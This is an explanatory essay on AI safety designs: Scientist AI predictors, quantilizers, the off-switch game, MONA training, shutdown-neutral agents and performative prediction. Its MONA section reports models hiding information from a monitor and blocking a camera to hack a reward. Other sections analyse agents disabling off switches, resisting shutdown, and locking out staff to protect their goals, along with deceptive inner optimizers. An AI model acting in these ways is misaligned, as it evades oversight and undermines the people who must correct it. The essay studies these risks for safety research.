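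LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The 2025 proposal included a quicker way to build one, by further training an existing language model to propose explanations and estimate risks. This guardrail would lack the full design's main safety advantage, because the underlying model would already have learned to imitate people. But Bengio and colleagues think experiments with it could still show whether their training method makes a system safer or more accurate.

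LawZero also wants the predictor to help with research in fields such as medicine and climate science. The 2025 proposal explains how a system without goals could suggest experiments by looking for those whose results should most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If two equally probable theories both predict that an alloy will survive at 500°C, but only one predicts that it will survive at 700°C, the system would suggest testing it at 700°C because the result could show which theory is right. People would decide whether to run the test.

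Announcing the 2026 paper, LawZero (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee. LawZero says it is already researching agents built on the predictor. It plans to put the agents' goals in code that people can inspect and to have the predictor check the agents' actions.

LawZero doesn't appear to have demonstrated a trained Scientist AI yet. The 2026 paper contains no results from a trained predictor, and the announcement describes experiments that LawZero proposes to run. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. For now, the evidence that a predictor can be both highly capable and free of its own goals consists mostly of theoretical arguments.

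## Agents designed to act on limited goals

A company that wants work done without a person approving every step needs an agent, not just a predictor. Some researchers have therefore designed agents with limited goals, or with limits on how hard they pursue them. Some of these agents choose only among fairly ordinary actions, and others treat their goals as guesses about what people want, look no further ahead than the next step, or have no preference about how long they keep running.

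### Quantilizers

Suppose an investment firm wants an AI agent to make money on the stock market. An expected utility maximizer would pick the most profitable plan it could find, even one that crashed the market, unless the firm had thought to penalize crashes in the utility function. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a safer kind of agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal.

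A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour, such as the probability that a human trader would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. If a trader would be equally likely to choose any of 100,000 plans and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer picks one of the 1,000 most profitable plans at random.

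Each of those plans had a probability of 1 in 100,000 and now has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In general, a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour, so

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

If human traders have a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. It gets that high only if every plan that would crash the market is among the most profitable 1 per cent. The bound covers every kind of harm, so the firm doesn't need a complete list of what could go wrong. Taylor also shows that no other rule with the same limit on harm gives the agent higher expected utility.

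An older idea is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. But a satisficer might build a maximizer and let it trade, because that plan could be good enough. A quantilizer is less likely to do this because human traders hardly ever build maximizers, so the base distribution would give the plan very little probability.

But the bound limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a human chemist has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Quantilizers therefore suit jobs that skilled people sometimes do very well, but are of little use for inventions that people would almost never come up with.

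Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when they make a series of decisions. If the trading agent applies its rule separately on three days, a particular sequence of three trades could be a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as it would be with a human trader. The bound then gives no protection against a sequence that would crash the market, even if a human trader would make it only one time in a million. The firm could restore the factor of 100 by having the agent choose a single plan for all three days. But a plan from the top 1 per cent of three-day plans will usually be less profitable than three separate choices from the top 1 per cent.

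Another weakness appears when ordinary actions can do great harm or great good. Suppose traders' plans do, on average, 5 units of harm and 6 units of good that the utility function leaves out. People might reasonably accept that balance. But a quantilizer could do up to 500 units of harm, and nothing guarantees that it would keep any of the good.

The base distribution is also hard to get right. If the firm learns it from records of human trading and wrongly gives market-crashing plans a probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent's chance of crashing the market could be as high as 1 per cent.

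### Robots that are unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that wants only what a particular person wants, but isn't sure what that is. For example, a household robot might be deciding whether to clear out its owner's attic. Clearing it would be worth +10 to her if it contains only junk and −8 if it contains things she wants to keep. The robot thinks these are equally likely, but the owner knows which is true.

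| Robot's choice | Only junk | Things she wants | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the off switch and clear the attic | +10 | −8 | 1 |
| Announce the plan and wait | +10 | 0, because she switches it off | 5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does best by waiting, since the owner will stop it exactly when stopping it is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad for her.

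The result depends on the owner's choice giving the robot information about what she wants. If the switch turned the robot off at random half the time, as it might in a lightning storm, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The robot leaves the switch to its owner because she knows more than it does about what she wants, not because it is generally willing to be off.

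People make mistakes, and the more confident the robot becomes, the less it has to learn from people. In the next table, the payoffs are the same, and the owner is equally likely to make a mistake whether the plan is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
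| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes a robot would be right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would also disregard its owner's objections, just when she most needs to be able to switch it off.

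They also analyse a person who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. Suppose the robot's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value to her, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is very uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on the action's value to her, and less if it expects the action to be very good and she often overrules its best guess.

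In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve this problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Forcing it to be more deferential reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly finds that a robot has little reason to defer to an irrational person if it is too certain, but defers too often to be much use if it is too uncertain.

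The owner may also make a bad choice because she can't see what the robot sees. Suppose it has found mould spreading through the boxes, so that clearing the attic is definitely worth +10 to her. She doesn't know about the mould and would switch the robot off. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10, even though the two want the same thing and she is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI has new reasons to disable its switch. The robot could tell her about the mould, but she would then have to rely on the machine she is supposed to be checking.

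Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a further limit that the robot in their game can learn about the owner's preferences only from her use of the switch. Suppose it could disable the switch, read her old letters to find out what she wants to keep, and then decide. If the letters settled the matter, this would be worth 5, the same as waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes. Waiting for an owner who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time is worth only 4.1. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working only as long as the owner is its best source of information.

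### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Developers can also limit an agent's goals through training. A participant in the discussion of Soares's argument suggested rewarding an agent for an hour of work at a time instead of for the final result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later developed and tested a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind, called *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

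They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers wouldn't want, through steps that work only in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow. MONA gives an action credit only for its own reward and for an overseer's opinion of it:

- Ordinary training: choose the action that maximizes its immediate reward + all expected later rewards
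- MONA: choose the action that maximizes its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another AI model, judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from an odd first step that would make a later reward easier to get.

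In the first of three experiments, a Google language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct and valid, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer. For a program that recognizes prime numbers, for instance, it could test only primes, so a program that always answered "yes" would pass. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, as judged by a separate set of good tests.

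In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether the applicant had money left over predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

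With ordinary training, the model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her nationality was given as Welsh, the model described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little money to spare. The monitor detected almost none of this, and average penalties were below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. But the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and switching the nationalities did not affect its score.

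The third experiment used a simulated grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole. The agent got 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 points for each move. A camera was meant to end the game after the first block, but the agent could use one block to obstruct the camera's view and then push both in. The second point offset the penalty for up to 100 extra moves, so agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block and finished.

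The experiments are small, and the two with language models had only two steps each. Farquhar and colleagues built a known trick into them, and also had to prompt the coding model to act like a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. But within each experiment the two methods used the same rewards, so the difference in behaviour came from how far into the future each method counted those rewards when training the agent.

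The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the researchers based their approval of each rewritten application on that decision. Once again, the model being trained learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone, this time to influence the copy. The method also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. A chatbot can still flatter its users, and a coding model can still write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test.

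### What short-sighted training costs

An overseer will reject some excellent actions along with the bad ones. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to train an agent with MONA to make such a move, because nobody would have approved it beforehand.

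In Go, the reward for winning measures exactly what the developers want, so giving up reward means playing worse. In the coding experiment, the reward was flawed, and the model that earned less of it wrote better programs. How much performance MONA gives up therefore depends on how well developers can measure success. The loss would be large for proving theorems, where a program can check the proofs, and perhaps small for running a company, where good-looking results are easier to fake.

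Developers can compromise by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In the camera experiment, longer horizons often improved performance but also made the trick more likely. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still notice and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

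Thornley, the philosopher who questioned the coherence theorems, wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent should not try to make anyone press the button or stop them from pressing it, even if it thinks it knows better than its operators.

He has proved that this combination is hard to get, and Thorstad explains the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It applies to agents that have transitive preferences, plan ahead, don't care about tampering with the shutdown button for its own sake, and meet a few other conditions. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to get after one.

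Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete history of what the agent does and what happens. A factory agent of this kind would rather make 50 parts than 40 in a five-hour run, but it has no preference between any five-hour run and any two-hour run. This lack of preference is a preferential gap, like the one between the teaching and nursing jobs, so it matters to Thornley that agents with such gaps can avoid money pumps.

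An example with invented numbers shows why such an agent shouldn't sacrifice output to avoid shutdown. Blocking the shutdown button would take time, so the factory agent would make two fewer parts, however long it ran.

| Choice | Parts if it stops after 2 hours | Parts if it runs for 5 hours | Chance of running for 5 hours | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20 | 50 | 50% | 35 |
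| Block the button | 18 | 48 | 90% | 45 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of parts would block the button. Thornley's agent would not, because it compares runs of the same length, and blocking leaves it with 18 parts instead of 20 in the shorter run and 48 instead of 50 in the longer one. Blocking makes a longer run more likely, but the agent has no preference for longer runs. It wouldn't cause a shutdown either, since walking over to press the button would also leave it with fewer parts at both lengths.

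Because the agent doesn't know how long it will run, this argument must also assume that the agent refuses any plan that is worse than another at every possible run length. It further assumes that blocking the button has some downside for the agent. Without one, the agent would have no reason either to block the button or to leave it alone.

### Training agents to be neutral about length

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried in 2026 to train agents with such preferences. According to Thorstad, their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game longer. An agent that kept choosing the same game length would receive less reward.

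Cullen and colleagues scored each agent in two ways. Neutrality measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Here Pr(L = l) is the probability that the game lasts l moves. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game. The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

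Thorstad objects that an agent can have a perfect Usefulness score and still do a poor job. In one example, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time and average about 500. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness.

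Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and either way you are better off having kept the money. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. But the taxpayer cares about staying out of jail, whereas Thornley designed his agent not to care how long it runs. The question is whether its operators can make sure it runs long enough. They can easily extend a factory agent's working day. It would be harder to look after an agent repairing a cable on the seabed, which might let its battery run out even with a charger within reach.

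Thorstad also doubts that people need to accept this trade-off. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something off the pavement to leaving it there, and still prefer to drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an AI agent might generally want to keep running but prefer to stop on request, either because it respects people's wishes or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous. If training reliably produced agents like that, few people would choose Thornley's design. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to create agents that always do what people want, and his design is meant to work even if an agent cares too little about people. But developers would also have to train agents to have the unusual preferences his design requires, and they have much less evidence about whether those preferences would persist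 outside a small grid.

Some researchers combine this approach with the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and receives a shutdown instruction along with them. The robot can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that preferences about the task shouldn't depend on preferences about shutdown, so that a stronger preference for completing the task doesn't imply a preference for staying on.

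### What these agents still want

None of these designs separates agency from desire. If an agent of any of the four kinds were building a bridge and its steel supplier went bankrupt, it would look for another. The quantilizer would do so because human engineers would. All four want the bridge in the behavioural sense, as Soares would predict for anything able to finish the job. They differ in how extreme their methods would be and whether they would treat their operators as an obstacle.

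The strength of a quantilizer's desire depends on q. When q is 100 per cent, the utility function has no influence and the agent only imitates ordinary behaviour. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a maximizer. MONA limits how far ahead training encourages an agent to pursue reward, and lengthening that horizon turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers can choose a weaker desire in both cases, but they will be under pressure to choose a stronger one whenever it gets more work done.

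The robot in the off-switch game wants its owner to get what she wants, and its desire isn't weak, since it pursues this as single-mindedly as any maximizer. Thornley's agent comes closest to lacking a desire, but only the desire to run for a longer or shorter time. It still wants as many parts as possible in whatever time it has. If stealing steel from another factory would give it more parts in both a two-hour run and a five-hour run, its preferences about run length wouldn't stop it.

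The designs also specify how an agent should choose, but developers of large models have to produce that behaviour through training. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA only removes the reward for multi-step tricks. A model that already favoured such tricks, perhaps as part of the character its developers tried to give it, might keep using them.

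## Whether a predictor stays a predictor

Agents with limited goals still want something, so anyone looking for an AI without desires is left with a pure predictor. But a system built only to predict could come to act like an agent. Its forecasts might change the events they describe, or training might give it a goal of its own. If it learned from human text, it might reproduce people's aims along with their words. Or somebody might put it inside a program that carries out plans.

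### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the risk that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is 10 per cent, most customers stay calm and the risk stays at 10 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, customers panic and the risk rises to 99 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate once published.

A common way to score forecasts is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. The expected log loss is

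for 10 per cent: −0.1 × ln 0.1 − 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325

for 99 per cent: −0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056

A predictor rewarded for accuracy on real events therefore does better by announcing 99 per cent and causing the run. It doesn't need to want to harm the bank, because log loss favours forecasts that are both confident and right. A forecast of 1 per cent would score just as well if it would also come true. A counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by forecasting as if nobody will read its answer, but then it can't predict what will happen after the newspaper publishes the forecast.

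*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of forecasts that influence what they forecast. In its main example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts can also make themselves wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes customers who learn how a credit model works and change the financial details it uses, until the model no longer predicts who will repay.

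Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things developers might aim for. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would change nothing. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss once its influence on the data is taken into account. These can differ even in a very simple case. Take a coin that has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50 per cent, and suppose each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points:

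| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (stable) | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| 66.7% (optimal) | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast exaggerates, but this makes the coin slightly more predictable, and that gain outweighs the error.

### When honest forecasts score worse

Statisticians have long used strictly proper scoring rules to reward honest forecasts when the forecasts don't affect outcomes. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects the best score only if she reports the probabilities she believes. Developers train language models with one of these rules, log loss. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the rules still work when the forecast affects the outcome.

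They found that the rules don't, in general, reward accuracy when forecasts influence outcomes. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast would be accurate once made, yet a different forecast scores better. This can happen even if the world dampens the forecast's influence, as it does with the coin. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

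One of their examples is also a bank run, but with a formula for how the risk p changes after publication:

risk after publication = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true. Applying log loss to the formula gives these results:

| Forecast | Risk after publication | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
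| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

A forecast of about 97 per cent scores best, although it makes a run very likely and also overstates the risk.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts. But under such rules, the reward for precision varies enormously with the true probability. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision when that probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. An AI system trained this way might be much worse at forecasting in the range where the reward is small. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

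A rule that guaranteed accuracy would still let the predictor choose among accurate forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the predictor would favour either the highest or the lowest of these, depending on the rule. The newspaper's forecast would be accurate, but publishing it might still cause the bank to fail.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy models in which outcomes depended linearly on the forecasts, so they don't show how large the errors would be in a real market.

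### Taking the influence out of the reward

One remedy is to treat the outcome as fixed while choosing the forecast. For example, the newspaper could always publish the risk that followed its previous forecast. Under the formula above, if it started at 50 per cent, the risk would be 47.6 per cent. It would publish that figure next, and later forecasts would gradually approach 10 per cent. If it started at 70 per cent, the risk would be 71.8 per cent, and later forecasts would climb towards 90 per cent.

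This procedure never rewards the predictor for causing a run. Oesterheld and colleagues think it could be safer for that reason, since the final forecast is honest and depends on accidents such as the starting point. But customers could still lose their savings because the newspaper happened to start at 70 per cent. The procedure may also never settle on a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data and the loss function has a suitable shape, and that it can fail to converge otherwise.

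People can also make a predictor look better by adapting to it, even if nobody designed it to influence them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because the participants adapted to it, while its way of making predictions stayed the same. A developer who compared several predictors by their accuracy in use and kept the best could end up selecting the one people adapted to most. Scientist AI's training rules forbid this kind of selection.

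Sometimes no forecast can come true. Suppose an epidemic always happens if schools stay open and never happens if they close, and a health ministry closes them whenever the forecast risk is above 50 per cent. A forecast above 50 per cent then prevents the epidemic, and a forecast of 50 per cent or less lets it happen. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and 0 and 100 per cent are the furthest from the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) discusses a case with this structure and solves it by asking for two forecasts, one for each action. The correct forecasts are 100 per cent if the schools stay open and 0 per cent if they close, and publishing them changes neither.

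The newspaper could similarly ask how likely a run is if the central bank guarantees everyone's deposits, and how likely if it doesn't. But customers read the newspaper too, so these forecasts would still influence the outcome unless the questions also specified how customers respond. And if the central bank acts on the forecasts, nobody finds out whether the one for the rejected option was right, so a predictor might misstate it to steer the bank toward the option that is easier to forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete so that one's gain is another's loss. A predictor then has little to gain from making the world easier to forecast, because that would help its competitors too.

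A predictor could also report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a way to construct the set so that it still holds after publication. The method always yields an answer, which is a single number when publication doesn't affect the question. In the bank example, a set would at least show readers that the risk depends on what the newspaper prints, though it would be harder to act on than a single figure.

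Bengio and colleagues keep the single figure but separate estimating from choosing. Their predictor treats an announcement as an intervention, something imposed from outside. Normally, a published forecast of 99 per cent is evidence that the bank's accounts looked bad beforehand. But if someone *made* the newspaper announce 99 per cent, the announcement would not be evidence about the accounts and would matter only for what customers do next. They suggest teaching the predictor this difference partly with small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes.

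Each question of this kind has one correct answer given the training data, so the predictor never has to choose between 10 and 99 per cent. The scaffold chooses between them using its written rules, and here it would pick 10 per cent as the less harmful forecast. If no forecast would come true once announced, the scaffold can pick the one with the smallest error.

This is a good answer to the incentive problem, because the predictor's training score doesn't depend on whether the bank fails. But the forecast can still influence the bank, so people have to decide which influence they want. That is easy when one forecast ruins a bank and the other doesn't, but it would be much harder in an election where one accurate forecast helps the government and another helps the opposition. The code also relies on the predictor's estimates of what each announcement would cause. If those estimates leaned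 towards a particular outcome, the choice would be biased even if the code applied a fair rule.

### Goals that form inside the network

Estimates could lean that way if the network contained an inner optimizer with a goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this worry prominent in their 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems."

Training adjusts a network until its loss is low, but it doesn't determine how the network achieves this. For example, a network that predicts a grandmaster's next move might learn to search for strong moves, because that is how the grandmaster finds them. This search is harmless if the network uses it only to predict the move, but a network that searched its own possible answers for ones that would achieve something in the world would be dangerous.

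Such a network could be hard to detect. If it represented that developers retrain predictors that make obvious mistakes, it would have an instrumental reason to answer accurately during training and give false answers only later, when they would serve its goal. Until then, it would give the same answers and have the same loss as an honest predictor.

Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in their training rewards a network for having such a goal. A predictor that matched the posterior on every question also couldn't give dishonest answers, whatever its internal workings. Real predictors never match the posterior exactly, so for those they rely on their argument that dangerous patterns of error are rare.

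One proposed safeguard gives safety questions at least a minimum weight in training, so that a network can't do badly on them and still have a low loss. This helps more against a network that answers safety questions badly in general than against one that is wrong only on selected occasions. Suppose safety questions carry 5 per cent of the weight, the network answers one in a thousand of them falsely, and each false answer adds 2 units of loss. The network's average loss rises by only 0.05 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0001, which developers would probably not notice.

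The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out. But a network's answers can be coordinated without memory. If its weights led it to underestimate every risk connected with one company, thousands of separate answers would err in the same direction.

Nobody has shown that a predictor trained this way would develop an inner optimizer with goals about the outside world, but a low loss can't rule one out.

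### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

A network can mislead people without having a goal. Suppose developers train a network on banks' records to answer inspectors' questions, and the inspectors grade its answers. Some banks forge their records well enough to fool the inspectors. The network might detect, from details that people overlook, that a bank's reserves don't exist. Its output could reflect this, or it could match the answer a fooled inspector would give, that the reserves are there.

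Both ways of answering get full marks when the inspectors are right, but the inspectors mark the true answer wrong when a forgery has fooled them. Training therefore favours a network whose answers match the inspectors' beliefs, even if the network contains better information. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to find a training method that gets a model to report the information it contains on questions where people can't check the answer.

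Bengio and colleagues reply, in part, that nobody grades their predictor's answers. The predictor learns separate probabilities for "the reserves exist" and "an inspector would say that the reserves exist", and the first probability has to help explain other records. If the predictor assigned high probabilities both to the reserves existing and to the bank missing a large payment next week, with nothing else to explain the missed payment, those probabilities would conflict, and training penalizes such conflicts.

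The hidden causes the Explainer proposes have to fit the answers in the same way. If the predictor's estimate depended on a scheming agent somewhere in the world, people should be able to find that agent among the stated causes.

Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem. The network might hold information in a form that it never turns into statements. It might also make deductions in its inner layers that don't show up in its answers. This would still meet their standard of caution, which rules out only confidence that the posterior doesn't support. A predictor could give an uncertain answer about the reserves and pass, even if its inner layers contained enough information to settle the question.

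They argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution, because it concerns the predictor's answers and the harm those answers lead to. That is reasonable where the answers are close to the posterior. If the posterior probability of fraud is 70 per cent and the predictor answers 70 per cent, what else the network represents doesn't matter much. But on hard questions the answers may be far from the posterior, and then people would badly want to know whether the network contains a better answer than the one it gave.

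### Predicting people who have goals

A language model trained on human text has to predict what people write when they are trying to get something. Given the opening of a letter from a banker who is hiding losses, a good model continues the letter so that it keeps hiding them. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, describes such a model as a simulator and the banker as a character it simulates. The character pursues goals, while the model would just as readily continue a letter from the auditor who catches him.

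On this view, a pretrained model isn't an agent, although it can produce agents. The danger depends on which character the text leads the model to produce and what happens to that character's words. For example, a fraudulent letter is fiction if it stays on the screen, but a scaffold might send it to a customer.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers how people could use such a model safely. A user might supply the title page of a careful scientist's paper and let the model predict the rest. But the model continues the text as its most likely author would. If the user asks for a discovery that no human could make, that author may be an advanced AI system, and the model would have to predict what kind. If it predicted one with harmful goals, it would write what that system would write. This risk grows as the user asks for more.

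A model that imitates people accurately does roughly what people would do, and people rarely try to take over the world. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two of the three researchers who argued that reward-seeking agents would take over the source of their reward, concluded in a 2025 paper that imitation learning probably does not pose an existential risk. The argument is weaker for a model that developers train further by reinforcement learning, since it no longer just imitates, and for requests that go beyond anything people have done.

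Imitation may still cause less serious problems. Lu and Bengio suggest that it could explain misbehaviour that doesn't serve the user's goal, such as an AI system breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. People often stand up for their colleagues, and a model might have learned to do the same from human writing. However, the effects of imitation are hard to separate from those of later training.

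Scientist AI's predictor would estimate how likely it is that the banker is hiding losses, rather than continue his letter. It might need a detailed model of how fraudsters think, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes the system more careful. Their reasoning is that a predictor that assigns a substantial probability to the fraud also assigns a high probability to the harm it would do, so the guardrail withholds more.

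This allows a system to predict what a character would say without speaking for that character. But because the predictor can also estimate next words, a user who wanted the dishonest banker's letter could write a short program that repeatedly gets the banker's probable next word from the predictor and adds it to the letter. The program would then produce the letter, even though the predictor's answers were all honest.

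### Where the goal is when a scaffold supplies it

The same trick works for actions. Imagine a program in charge of keeping a struggling bank open. It lists possible actions, asks a predictor how likely the bank is to survive after each, and carries out the best. It also has a guardrail against causing another bank to fail. The numbers are invented:

| Action | Chance that the bank survives | Chance that another bank fails |
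|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 1% |
| Borrow from the central bank | 85% | 1.2% |
| Borrow, and lock out the staff who could change the program's goal | 88% | 1.2% |
| Spread a false rumour about a rival | 90% | 30% |

Without the guardrail, the program spreads the rumour. The predictor has no preference about any of this. If somebody changed one line of code so that the program tried to close the bank, the predictor would answer the new questions just as well. Christiano proposed this test for whether a system wants something. That line of code contains the goal, and the predictor has the skill to achieve it. Neither does anything by itself, but together they make an agent that, in the behavioural sense, wants the bank to survive.

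Bengio and colleagues accept this and want any agency to be in code or human procedures that people can inspect. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, such as a database search, its training should reward it for better estimates and never for what happens in the world afterwards.

Lu and Bengio add that, besides allowing or blocking a plan, the surrounding software can request a different one from the scaffold or pass the decision to a person. It could do this, for example, if a proposed software patch might interrupt an essential service.

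### What a visible goal does and doesn't fix

Putting the goal in readable code removes one serious danger, which is that nobody knows the system's goal. People can read and change the goal, as with the party planner in Smallville, and here they can do so before starting the program.

The guardrail doesn't remove the danger that comes from pursuing the goal. In the bank example, it blocks the rumour because raising the probability of another bank failing from 1 to 30 per cent increases the log-odds by about 3.7, far above the threshold of 0.5 used for the electric heater. The program then takes the next best action, borrowing the money and locking out the staff, which the guardrail allows because it adds about 0.18 to the log-odds. As Bostrom predicts, the program has a reason to protect its goal because people might change it, even though every line of its code is open to inspection.

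The designers could have prevented this by making the guardrail check for loss of human control as well. Bengio and colleagues give this as an example of a harm to specify, and they include actions that make it harder for people to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. But somebody has to think of each such harm and define it well. A reader can't tell from a harmless-looking goal, such as keeping a bank open, which plans it will lead to.

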